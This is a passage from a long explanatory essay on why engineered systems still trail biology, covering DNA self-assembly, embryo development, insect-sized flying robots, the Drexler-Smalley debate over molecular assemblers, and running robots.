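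Yields ranged from 23% down to about 1% for the largest blocks. A solution can hold only so much DNA, so a design with more kinds of brick has fewer copies of each, and matching bricks take longer to meet. The best results took five to seven days at a nearly constant temperature.

Another approach is to join finished origami together. In 2017, a group at Caltech combined 64 different origami tiles in three rounds, into groups of 4, then 16, then 64. The yields of the three rounds were about 93%, 48% and 2%, according to Wintersinger, Minev and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-micron crisscross structures from combinatorially assembled DNA-origami slats*.

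Wintersinger and colleagues did better with slats, rods of DNA origami that cross one another in layers. Most slats are 450 nanometres long, and each has up to 32 sticky sites. The sites are so weak that a slat stays in place only if it binds to many others at once. Loose slats rarely come together correctly by chance, so almost nothing grows until the researchers add a seed that holds the first few in position. The largest sheet had 1,022 different slats and weighed 5.4 gigadaltons, a thousand times as much as one origami. The researchers added about 200 slats at a time and waited about 60 hours at each stage. More than 22% of the sheets were complete at the end.

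Slats share a limited set of sticky sequences, so two can line up side by side and bind where the designer did not intend. Aquilina, Katzmeier and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for designing micron-scale crisscross DNA megastructures*, wrote software that searches for the arrangement with the fewest unintended matches. The software let them build thicker shapes, including a bird with 368 different slats, seven layers and a wingspan of two micrometres. William Shih, who led both slat projects, told Boettner (2026), in *Building big with DNA gets a software upgrade*, that showing something can be done is different from doing it with very low error rates.

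A group at Arizona State University uses software to find the fewest kinds of cube-shaped DNA block that will assemble into a chosen shape. ASU News' *ASU scientists create a new way to assemble complex structures at the nanoscale* (2026) reports that about 400 blocks formed a structure more than 500 nanometres across, with a mass of about 2 gigadaltons. The group considers it the largest three-dimensional DNA structure that is not a crystal. The bird should weigh about the same, if its slats are as heavy as those in the flat sheet.

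How much a designer can reuse parts depends on the shape. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) simulated sticky cubes in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* and compared a square of four with a straight rod of four. The square needs only one kind of cube, with two sticky faces at right angles, because the fourth cube closes the ring. The rod needs different cubes for its middle and its ends, or it would never stop growing. Viruses build their shells from many copies of a few proteins, which keeps the instructions short.

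| Structure | Distinct parts | Width | Mass (megadaltons) | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origami rectangle (2006) | A scaffold and over 200 staples | About 100 nm | About 5 | 90% |
| Largest brick block without repeats (2017) | 33,511 strands | Over 100 nm | 536 | About 1% |
| Joined origami tiles (2017) | 64 origami | – | – | 2% in the last round |
| Slat sheet (2022) | 1,022 origami | 2 μm | 5,400 | Over 22% |
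| Slat bird (2026) | 368 origami | 2 μm | About 2,000 | – |
| DNA cubes (2026) | A small set, about 400 blocks in all | Over 500 nm | About 2,000 | – |

### Why errors add up

Suppose a structure takes 10,000 steps to assemble and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent and permanent, the chance of a perfect product is 0.999^10,000, which is about 5 in 100,000. To get a perfect product half the time, each step would have to fail no more than 7 times in 100,000.

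The yields in the table are much higher than this because they include structures with missing parts. In a test on small squares, Wintersinger and colleagues found about 97% of the slats in place after three days. If the 1,022-slat sheets were equally well filled, a typical sheet would lack about 30 slats, and the chance of a sheet having every slat would be about 3 in 100 trillion. The researchers counted a sheet as complete if its corners and middle looked filled at low magnification. A sheet can keep its shape with 30 slats missing, but a machine that needed every part would not work.

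Reversible binding removes some errors before they become permanent. A strand in the wrong place usually matches fewer bases than the right one would, so random motion knocks it loose sooner. This works only in a narrow range of temperatures, because heat also breaks the correct bonds and cold preserves the wrong ones. *The polyhedral structure underlying programmable self-assembly* (2025) describes cooling triangular origami from 40°C to 25°C at a rate that would take more than nine days. Even so, the researchers expected a low yield, because the bonds they could make were not strong enough to suppress every unwanted structure.

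At equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right parts at a given site is e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the difference in their binding energies and kT is the thermal energy. An error rate of one in 1,000 needs a difference of about 7 kT, and one in a million needs about 14 kT. Strengthening the right and wrong bonds by the same amount does not reduce the error rate.

Cells can do better by using energy to check the same choice twice, a process biologists call proofreading. John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio worked out the principle in the 1970s. After a part binds, the cell uses fuel to carry out a step that is hard to reverse, and a wrong part then gets a second chance to fall off. If one wrong part in 1,000 survives each check, only one in a million survives both, and 10,000 steps would give a perfect product 99% of the time. When cells copy DNA, enzymes also cut out wrong bases and replace them, which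 leaves roughly one error per billion bases.

Engineers have borrowed part of this idea. In 2003, Erik Winfree and Renat Bekbolatov showed how to replace each tile in a DNA pattern with a block of four, so that growth stalls after one mistake unless a second mistake follows. The stall gives the wrong tile time to fall off. This makes errors less likely while the structure is growing, but it doesn't repair later damage.

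### How an embryo builds a body

Nearly every cell in an embryo inherits the same genome, but cells turn on different genes depending on their ancestry and signals from other cells. One set of instructions for making muscle can therefore serve every muscle in the body. An adult human has more than 30 trillion cells, while the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 959, not counting its eggs and sperm. Yet both have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the human genome is only about 30 times as long.

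A DNA structure without repeated parts needs more instructions as it gets bigger. Ong's largest block contains 1.7 million bases of sequence in about a thousandth of a cubic micrometre. A structure the size of an adult worm, built in the same way, would need about 7 × 10^15 bases, about 70 million times as many as the worm's genome contains. The comparison is a little unfair, because the genome does not fix, and does not need to fix, the position of every molecule in the worm.

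Cells need to turn on the right genes in the right places. A fruit fly mother leaves RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the head end of her egg, which is about 500 micrometres long. The protein spreads toward the tail and breaks down on the way, so its concentration falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 100 micrometres. At that rate, a 10% error in measuring the concentration shifts the apparent position by about 10 micrometres, which is more than the distance between neighboring nuclei.

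The fly embryo reduces this error by combining several signals. In 2013, a group at Princeton measured the protein levels of four genes that respond to Bicoid, to other signals from the mother and to one another. Within about three hours of laying, these levels together were enough to locate a nucleus to about 1% of the egg's length, or 5 micrometres. Embryos can also correct larger errors. If the mother has extra copies of the gene for Bicoid, the head region starts out too big, but many of the surplus cells die and the larva can still turn out normal.

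*C. elegans* develops by an almost fixed sequence of cell divisions, which John Sulston and colleagues traced through a microscope. The animal makes 1,090 body cells, and 131 of them die at predictable points, leaving 959 in the adult. If each of roughly 1,000 divisions had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of worms would have the full set of cells, but real worms vary much less than that.

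Worm cells can sometimes replace one another as well. When researchers used a laser to kill a cell that was about to help form the vulva, a neighboring cell took over its role. Many other worm cells cannot be replaced this way.

In good conditions, about 99% of the worm's eggs hatch, but perhaps half of human embryos never reach birth, often because they have the wrong number of chromosomes. So a low yield alone does not distinguish engineered assembly from embryonic development.

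### Cells and robots that copy embryos

In 2018, Satoshi Toda and colleagues in Wendell Lim's group at the University of California, San Francisco, programmed mouse cells to sort themselves into layers. They gave the cells artificial receptors that turn on chosen genes when a cell touches a particular type of neighbor. In one design with two cell types, A and B, contact with A cells made B cells produce large amounts of a sticky protein and gather in the center. The B cells also began to display a signal that made the A cells touching them produce a small amount of the sticky protein. Those A cells formed a middle layer, and the rest stayed outside.

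A few hundred cells formed this three-layered ball in about a day. When the researchers cut one open, it closed up and restored its layers within another day. The researchers designed the program, but the cells could already stay alive, divide and make proteins, so this is a redesign of living cells.

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard reported a swarm of 1,024 robots called Kilobots, which contain no biological parts. Each robot is about 3 centimeters wide, moves on vibrating legs and exchanges infrared signals with its neighbors. All the robots had the same program and the same picture of the target shape. Four robots marked the starting point. The others measured their distance from nearby robots to work out their coordinates, then moved around the edge of the group until they were inside the shape and could stop.

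The swarm formed a star, a wrench and a letter K, in around 12 hours each. A *C. elegans* egg takes about 14 hours to become a larva with 558 cells, but it also has to make those cells.

In 2025, Matthew Devlin and colleagues built robots that copy a different feature of embryos, whose tissue can flow like a liquid while it takes shape and then stiffen. The 20 disc-shaped robots hold on to one another with magnets and push their neighbors with motorized gears around their rims. By varying how hard and how steadily they push, the robots can flow into a new shape as a group or become rigid enough to support a person's weight. They rely on polarized light from outside to set the direction of their pushing, whereas an embryo makes its own signals.

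The closest laboratory copies of embryos are made of stem cells. In 2022, Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew mouse stem cells for eight days into structures with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, without an egg, sperm or a womb. Only about 0.5% of the clumps of cells got that far. These models rely on existing biology, since the researchers supplied the right mixture of cells and conditions and an evolved genome controlled the rest.

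### What engineered assembly still lacks

None of the engineered systems without living cells makes its own parts. For one 192-slat design, a laboratory robot had to make more than 12,000 liquid transfers before assembly could begin. Bacteria can make DNA parts more cheaply, but then a living organism is producing the parts. Nano Magazine's *DNA origami hits the big time* (2017) reports that Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich used *E. coli* in a two-litre vessel to produce the strands for 163 milligrams of DNA rods.

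Engineered self-assembling systems also mostly lack active error correction. A finished DNA sheet cannot detect a missing slat and make a new one. Aquilina and colleagues used magnetic beads to remove leftover slats after assembly, then checked the products under a microscope. The Kilobots could detect and work around some stalled robots, but could not repair them.

The widest gap may be in the number of different parts that one program can produce. The Kilobots all ran the same program and remained identical machines. Toda's three-layered ball started with two separately engineered types of cell. In another experiment, the group started with a single type, which split into two types and formed two layers. *C. elegans* starts as one cell and produces 118 classes of nerve cell, in addition to its other cell types.

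## Why do insects still outfly insect-sized robots?

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, steers itself and can fly for hours on stored sugar. Robots weighing about a gram can now accelerate and flip about as fast as insects, but the most agile ones get their electricity through a wire. In October 2026, a Chinese group reported the first sustained battery-powered flight by a robot weighing less than a gram. The flight lasted about four minutes, and the robot could not steer.

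### What a bee does with 50 milliwatts

A honeybee weighs about 100 milligrams and beats its wings about 230 times per second. Bees lift 2 to 2.5 grams per watt, according to *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*, a post by the makers of the RoboBee robot. A honeybee therefore needs 40 to 50 milliwatts to fly. Burning sugar releases about 16 kilojoules per gram, so an hour of flight takes roughly 10 milligrams of sugar.

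A bee cruises at about 7 metres per second, finds flowers several kilometres from its hive, lands on them while they sway, refuels there and navigates home. Its wings often hit leaves and stems, but it keeps flying.

### Why small flight is hard

Small flyers have to flap quickly. Lift grows with a wing's area and with the square of its speed, and a flapping wing's speed is proportional to its length L times its flapping frequency f. For flyers of the same shape, lift is therefore proportional to f²L⁴, while weight is proportional to L³. To stay in the air, f must be proportional to 1/√L, so a flyer a tenth as long must flap about three times as often.

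Air friction also has a much greater effect on small wings. Engineers describe this with the Reynolds number, which is the wing's speed times its width, divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (about 1.5 × 10^-5 square metres per second). The lower the number, the more friction matters. It is in the tens of millions for an airliner. A fruit fly's wing is about a millimetre wide and moves at about 2 metres per second, which gives a little over 100. An airliner's wing produces nearly 20 times as much lift as drag, but a fruit fly's produces less than twice as much. *Bridging Biology and Engineering* notes that robots of the same size fly at similarly low Reynolds numbers, so they have the same problem.

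Magnetic motors become less efficient as they shrink. Suppose every part of a motor is a tenth as long, but each square millimetre of wire carries the same current. The wire's volume falls a thousandfold, and so do the heat it produces and the magnetic force on it. The moving parts also travel only a tenth as far per turn, so each turn does a ten-thousandth of the work. At the same number of turns per second, the small motor therefore produces ten times as much heat for each unit of work. Spinning it faster would help, but it would then need gears, and friction in gears and bearings also gets worse at small sizes.

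Most robots under a gram use materials that change shape under a voltage. Piezoelectric ceramics bend, and soft rubbery cylinders called dielectric elastomer actuators lengthen. The ceramics typically need about 200 volts and the soft actuators nearly 2,000, while a lithium battery supplies 3.7 volts. A robot that carries a battery also has to carry a circuit to raise the voltage, which adds weight and wastes energy.

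The main flight muscles of flies and bees deform the thorax, the middle section of the body, instead of pulling directly on the wings. A hinge turns this movement into flapping. *A Biomimetic Flapping Mechanism for Insect Robots Driven by Indirect Flight Muscles* explains that the thorax also stores energy, which helps the insect flap quickly and efficiently.

### Robots approach insects in agility

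*Acrobatics at the insect-scale* (Kim, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 750-milligram MIT robot with four soft actuators, each flapping a wing 330 times per second. The robot flipped over twice in 0.17 seconds. Its peak rotation of 7,200 degrees per second was 40% faster than a fruit fly's.

The same group then improved the controller in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2025). They started with a program that plans ahead and allows for wind and modeling errors but runs too slowly to use in flight, and trained a small neural network to imitate it. This cut each update to a few microseconds. The robot reached 1.97 metres per second and accelerated at 11.7 metres per second squared, compared with up to 10 for insects making sharp turns. In a wind of 1.6 metres per second, it stayed within about 5 centimetres of its path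 on average.

Kevin Chen, who leads the group, said in MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot that can fly* that the robot was comparable to insects in speed, acceleration and pitching angle. That is fair for short laboratory flights, but a cruising honeybee is more than three times as fast. Insects can probably also accelerate into a turn faster. Their angular acceleration reaches 3,000 radians per second squared, while Kim and colleagues measured an average of about 800 when their robot spun around a post. This comparison is rough because it compares an insect's peak with a robot's average.

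Insects' wing hinges also last much longer than robots'. They contain resilin, a rubbery protein that can survive 300 million cycles of stretching, whereas the plastic film in robot hinges fails after about 300,000. Resilin would last about 360 hours of flight at a bee's flapping rate, while the plastic would last 15 minutes at the robot's rate.

An older version of the MIT hinge tore after about 200 seconds. Kim and colleagues extended the hinge along the whole wing, which reduced the peak stress more than a thousandfold, and the robot then hovered for 1,000 seconds. The actuators became the weakest part and needed replacing after about 1,550 seconds of long flights. A worker honeybee may fly for more than 30 hours in its life, covering 800 kilometres.

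Soft robots cope well with collisions. When the MIT researchers blocked a flapping wing with a stick and then removed it, the wing returned to its full stroke within four beats. *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) describes a butterfly-sized robot with a soft actuator and flexible wings that can recover even from being crushed.

### Robots that carry their own power

RoboBee was the first insect-sized robot to stay in the air without a wire. In a 2019 paper, Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues describe a 259-milligram version with four wings, piezoelectric actuators and solar cells. It used 110 to 120 milliwatts, so it supported about as much weight per watt as a bee does. But the solar cells needed light three times as strong as sunlight, and the robot had no onboard control. Hou reports in *Image of the Day* that it flew for about half a second.

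Jafferis and colleagues could not use an ordinary battery because the available ones weighed more than four times as much as the 90-milligram flying mechanism. Small batteries are mostly packaging because they have so much surface for their volume. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* describes another group's 1.8-gram robot, which took off on power from radio waves but flew for less than a second.

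CoulombFly, a robot that Chinese researchers announced in 2024, flew for an hour in natural sunlight. It weighs 4.21 grams, about 40 times as much as a honeybee, and its propeller is 10 centimetres wide. Its motor has rings of charged parts that attract and repel one another. The motor runs at a high voltage, which allows a low current, so it produces little heat. CGTN (2024) reports that such a motor could need less than a tenth of a magnetic motor's power for the same lift.

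The usual figure for CoulombFly's efficiency is 30.7 grams of lift per watt. But the power system uses 0.568 watts to support 4.21 grams, or 7.4 grams per watt, so the higher figure apparently leaves out losses in the electronics. Even at 7.4 grams per watt, CoulombFly is about three times as efficient as a bee. It has no way to steer, though, and is sensitive to changes in the light, according to TweakTown's *World's lightest and smallest sunlight-powered rotorcraft created*. A mechanical failure ended its one-hour flight, Kurious reports.

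The battery-powered robot in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an insect in size. It has four piezoelectric actuators arranged in a cross and a wingspan of 6.8 centimetres. The robot weighs 984 milligrams, more than half of which is battery and electronics. It climbed more than 10 metres in one test and flew for over 240 seconds in another.

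In the table, the power figures for the honeybee and the 2025 MIT robot come from their lift per watt.

| Flyer | Mass | Power | Grams supported per watt | Longest flight | Energy source | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 100 mg | 40–50 mW | 2–2.5 | Hours | Sugar | Its own senses and brain |
| RoboBee (2019) | 259 mg | 110–120 mW | 2.2–2.4 | 0.5 s | Lamp and solar cells | None |
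| CoulombFly (2024) | 4.21 g | 568 mW | 7.4 | 1 hour | Sunlight | None |
| MIT soft robot (2025) | 750 mg | About 780 mW | 1.0 | 1,000 s | Wire | Outside cameras and computer |
| MIT robot with sensors (2026) | 1.29 g | 2.16 W | 0.6 | 30 s | Wire | Onboard sensors, human pilot |
| Lu's robot (2026) | 984 mg | 400 mW | 2.5 | Over 240 s | Battery | Height only |

### An energy budget for one gram

Lu's robot and RoboBee use about as much power per gram as a bee. A hovering insect needs roughly 45 milliwatts of mechanical power per gram, but its flight muscles turn only about a tenth of their fuel's energy into work, so it uses about 450 milliwatts per gram. Lu's circuit is 45% efficient, so about 180 of the robot's 400 milliwatts reach the actuators. The insect flies for much longer because its fuel holds far more energy.

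Lu's battery weighs 350 milligrams and holds 10 milliamp-hours at 3.7 volts, or 133 joules. The table shows how long a one-gram flyer could stay airborne with 350 milligrams of various energy stores, if its power use stayed constant.

| Energy store (350 mg) | Energy | Power used | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 13,300 J | 450 mW | 8 hours |
| Sugar | 5,600 J | 450 mW | 3.5 hours |
| Lu's battery | 133 J | 400 mW | 5.5 minutes |
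| Battery as good as a phone's | 315 J | 400 mW | 13 minutes |
| Battery as good as a phone's, with a perfect circuit | 315 J | 180 mW | 29 minutes |

In a discharge test at takeoff current, the real robot's battery lasted 280 seconds instead of the 333 this calculation predicts, because small batteries waste energy when they discharge quickly. The gap was wider when the robot controlled its height. Average power rose to 634 milliwatts, which should have allowed 210 seconds, but the battery lasted only about 125.

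Insects don't usually carry a third of their weight in pure sugar. A honeybee can carry that much nectar, but nectar is often more than half water. Even with only 100 milligrams of sugar, the one-gram insect could fly for about an hour, more than ten times as long as the robot could on a battery 3.5 times as heavy as the sugar.

Part of the insect's advantage is that it takes oxygen from the air, while a battery contains all its own reactants. But burning a gram of sugar takes only about a gram of oxygen, so even if the insect had to carry its oxygen, its supplies would still hold about 20 times as much energy per gram as Lu's battery.

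Robots could burn fuel too. In 2020, researchers at the University of Southern California made an 88-milligram crawling robot that ran on methanol. Its artificial muscles had to heat up and cool down with each stroke, which is far too slow for flapping wings.

### Flying without outside help

A fruit fly senses its own rotation with two small beating organs called halteres. Its antennae help it sense gravity, three simple eyes on top of its head detect the horizon, and its large compound eyes guide navigation and landing. MIT's acrobatic robots had none of these sensors, so cameras around the room tracked them about 400 times per second, and a separate computer controlled their wings.

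In 2026 the group put sensors and a computer on a larger robot (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*). The robot carries a motion sensor, a laser rangefinder that measures height and a small camera that tracks the ground. With a control chip and circuit boards, the package weighs 244 milligrams. The motion sensor alone weighs as much as 14 fruit flies, and the camera almost as much as a honeybee.

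Using only these sensors and the chip, the robot hovered for 10 seconds with a typical sideways error of about 2 centimetres. It estimates its position by adding up its measured speed, so small errors accumulate. In other flights, lasting up to 30 seconds, it flew out of view of the laboratory's cameras, passed obstacles and landed on a sunflower. A person chose the route with a joystick, and an outside computer processed the sensor data.

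Chen says the robot in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026) was the first flying microrobot to do its own sensing and computing. It can stabilize itself and follow a given path, but it cannot yet choose one, and it still needs a wire for power. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a battery and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams. Even if all 1.5 grams were battery, with as much energy per gram as Lu's, the robot would probably fly for only about two minutes.

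Lu's robot avoids most of the control problem. When the robot tips, a light cylinder on a 7-centimetre arm catches the air and pushes the robot upright, like the feathers on a dart. But all four actuators share one electrical signal, so the robot cannot push harder on one side to turn.

More independent robots are much heavier. Before the MIT robot, the smallest flyer that could do all its own sensing and computing was an 18-gram quadcopter, about 180 times as heavy as a honeybee. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes a robot that carries its own battery and balances itself, but the robot's motors, circuit board and battery did not shrink in proportion to its wings.

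The fly controls its flight with a brain of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. More than half of the neurons process vision, and only about 1,300 carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which operates the wings and legs. Signals from the halteres can reach the steering muscles without passing through the brain, so a fly can correct a wobble within a few wingbeats while its brain handles slower decisions, such as where to land.

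The MIT robot divides the work in a similar way. The chip handles fast stabilization, and the pilot makes the slower choices. Stabilization needs little computing. The chip updates its commands 480 times per second using about a quarter of the capacity of one of its two cores. But the robot's electronics use 120 milliwatts, while an entire fruit fly would need less than half a milliwatt to fly if it were as efficient as a bee.

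Hsiao and colleagues think the same chip could also plan a route, because the pilot needed to give only one or two commands per second. But the pilot also recognized the sunflower and judged where the robot could land, and the robot would need another camera to attempt either.

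## Why have these gaps lasted?

The best computer-designed enzymes improved several hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, yet nobody has built the self-copying machine that von Neumann described in the late 1940s. A single cause is unlikely to account for both. There are five plausible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of progress:

- Engineers cannot mass-produce parts at molecular scale. Gaps should then be widest where performance depends on fine structure, and machines with borrowed biological parts should beat wholly synthetic ones.
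- Engineered parts are good, but engineers combine them badly. Machines should then match organisms part by part and still lose overall, and a better arrangement of the same parts should bring large gains.
- A machine depends on an outside supply chain, while an organism carries its own. Machines should then run well but do badly at growing, healing and copying themselves.
- Few customers need what the organism does. Gaps should then be small where buyers will pay, and shrink once money arrives.
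- There are too many possible designs to search by hand. Gaps should then close quickly once computers do the searching, even without new materials or factories.

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits the eight gaps.

| Gap | Small parts | Integration | Supply chain | Few customers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
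| Self-repair | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Molecular motors | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Spider silk | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Enzymes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Gathering carbon and nitrogen | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Building like an embryo | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Insect-sized flight | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

No single explanation covers every gap. Difficulty with small parts does not explain the enzyme gap, because bacteria can already make most proteins that a designer specifies. It does not explain the carbon and nitrogen gaps either, since industry gathers both elements efficiently with large equipment. Poor integration also does not explain the carbon and nitrogen gaps. Nor does it explain the silk gap, because a thread has few parts to coordinate.

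Supply chains do not explain the gaps in molecular motors, enzymes or insect-sized flight, because the machines fall short even when people supply every part. A lack of customers cannot explain the enzyme gap, because chemical companies would buy better catalysts. The difficulty of searching for designs by hand does not explain the gaps in self-copying, repair, silk, and carbon and nitrogen, because engineers often know what they want to build but cannot make it, or cannot make it cheaply.

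### The dispute over machines that place atoms

Plants grow wood at a microscopic scale, whereas factories process materials with heat and then assemble large pieces. Ellery (2020) blames this difference for many failed attempts to copy biology in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed overcoming this difference with molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize, thought such machines were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between them.

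Smalley argued that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction site and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that no one had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes position whole molecules, and each atom stays in place because it is bonded to its neighbors. An assembler would do the same with a mechanical arm. Good alignment would speed up the intended reaction, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted ones. Drexler calculated that such a machine could carry out about a million steps per second with very few errors.

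Smalley then argued that the comparison with enzymes weakened Drexler's case. Enzymes need water, Smalley wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and no organism makes steel or silicon crystals. A dry assembler would need chemistry that nobody knew. Simply pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. Smalley expected that an arm could reliably carry out very few reactions.

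The claim about water was too strong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was harder to answer, because Drexler relied mostly on calculations.

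The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in a 2005 debate, recorded in *Nanotechnology* (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005). He agreed that cells prove sophisticated molecular machines are possible, but denied that cells prove Drexler's rigid designs would work. In warm water, friction overwhelms inertia, surfaces stick together and random motion shakes every part. Drexler would use very stiff materials to resist the shaking, whereas cells use soft materials and make use of it. For example, collisions with water molecules help a muscle protein change shape, and drifting parts assemble themselves when they meet and bind to matching parts.

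If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness s, random motion moves it by about √(kT/s). At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the length of a chemical bond. A stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, more like that of a soft protein, gives 0.2 nanometres, longer than a typical bond between carbon atoms. Random motion therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's machines, but they would need stiff parts, and nobody knows how to assemble those atom by atom in useful quantities.

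John Storrs Hall, another speaker at the debate, pointed out that ATP synthase has a motor and a shaft, which animals lack at larger scales. Hall took this as a sign that mechanical engineering suits the nanoscale. Hall also had a molecular gear that was over 90% efficient in simulation, though nobody had built one. Jones later wrote that the best design depends on the environment. Rigid machines might work in a vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero, but medicine needs machines that work in warm water.

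Experiments have settled part of the dispute. Cornell researchers had already used the tip of a microscope in 1999 to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. An electric current released the molecule from the tip, so stickiness did not prevent the transfer. In 2008 a team led from Osaka swapped individual silicon and tin atoms at room temperature. In 2013 David Leigh's group made a molecular ring that moves along a track and joins amino acids in the order they appear on it. The ring works in an organic solvent, but it takes hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome joins about 20 amino acids per second.

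Positional chemistry is therefore possible, and it doesn't always need enzymes or water. But these experiments cover only a few reactions and are far slower than Drexler predicted, so Smalley's doubts about building a whole assembler still stand. Soft materials have produced much more so far, including large DNA structures and working enzymes. This supports Jones's view that they are the practical route, though the comparison is not quite fair because few people have worked on rigid machines. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* complains of a lack of serious effort after 2008 to resolve the question.

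### Why animals outrun robots

The most direct evidence on integration comes from running. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares animals and robots in five subsystems. The table shows its main results for runners heavier than a kilogram.

| Subsystem | Engineering's advantages | Biology's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and fuel tanks refill about ten times as fast as digestion | Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries |
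| Frame | Carbon fiber is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its density as bone, and about 10 times as strong | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks |
| Actuation | Motors produce at least 10 times as much power per kilogram as muscle | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much torque per kilogram as a motor without gears |
| Sensing | Strain gauges detect much smaller changes | A human has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, while a robot has a handful of sensors |
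| Control | Cables carry signals with less than a thousandth of the delay | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of a similar type |

Engineered parts were as good as or better than biological ones on most measures, and suitable gears and springs can remove muscle's advantage in torque. Yet the animals had better range, agility and robustness. Burden and colleagues concluded that the main problem was integrating the parts. They listed four obstacles: engineers lack good measures of running performance, improving one part can make another worse, combined parts behave in unexpected ways, and there are too many combinations to try. The last obstacle is the search explanation, so the two explanations overlap.

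To support their conclusion, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best parts of animals and machines, such as muscles, body fat and carbon-fiber bones. They suspected that engineers still could not make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation with perfect information. But they did not run the simulation, so this is an informed guess.

Burden (2024) acknowledges in *Why can animals outrun robots?* that fat explains much of an animal's advantage in range if the runner cannot refuel. The team also had no satisfactory measure of agility or robustness, and kept the overall comparison qualitative partly to avoid arguments about colleagues' robots. Integration explains less of the gap at insect size, where the biological parts are often better too.

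Robots have since become much faster. In 2024 Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots at every size. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58, and three days later another ran it in 8.86, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Robots' endurance has also improved quickly. ASME's *Walking Before They Run* reports that only six of 21 humanoids finished a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, and that the fastest needed three battery changes. A year later a humanoid won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

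Humans are slow runners for their size, so other mammals are a harder test. BP2, the 36-kilogram four-legged robot in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, reached 10.74 metres per second outdoors. The paper's scaling law predicts about 16.6 for a mammal of that mass, so the robot reached roughly 65% of the expected speed. (The paper calls BP2 the first legged robot to exceed 10 metres per second, but the Beijing sprinters had averaged more than that a month before it appeared.)

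BP2 is good evidence that integration matters. Designers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible, but BP2's designers treated the legs as heavy pendulums hanging from a shared, movable beam. A swinging leg pushes on the body, whose movement can help another leg change direction. In their model of a 10-metre-per-second run, the hip at one moment needs about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what the motor can produce. The movement of the other parts makes up much of the difference.

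Better parts have also helped. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) credits recent progress to new motors as well as to control programs trained in simulation. Older motors needed high gear ratios, which added friction and left the joints vulnerable to impacts. Newer motors are wide and flat and need less gearing, so the joint can give way when a foot hits the ground. Neither torque nor power per kilogram captures this advantage, which fits Burden's suspicion that engineers have been measuring parts wrongly.

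Robots still have more trouble with surprises than with speed. The robot that finished its run in 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier at the end and fell over. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that crossed 340 metres of forest, including logs and exposed roots, using only its own sensors and computer. Indoors it reached 4.25 metres per second while leaping over a 60-centimetre step, whereas most earlier obstacle-crossing robots reached about 1 metre per second. But Frey and colleagues note that simulators still cannot reproduce feet tangling in vegetation or sinking into soft ground, which makes it hard to train robots for those conditions.

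### Supply chains and customers

Running also shows the effect of investment. Frey and colleagues date the boom in humanoid robots to 2022, and the records fell four years later. At the first robot games in 2025, the winner of the 400 metres took 88 seconds, about twice the human record. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that the phone maker Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the 2026 games. Burden and colleagues add that industry's need to manufacture efficiently at scale has shaped the parts available to robot builders more than the needs of running robots have.

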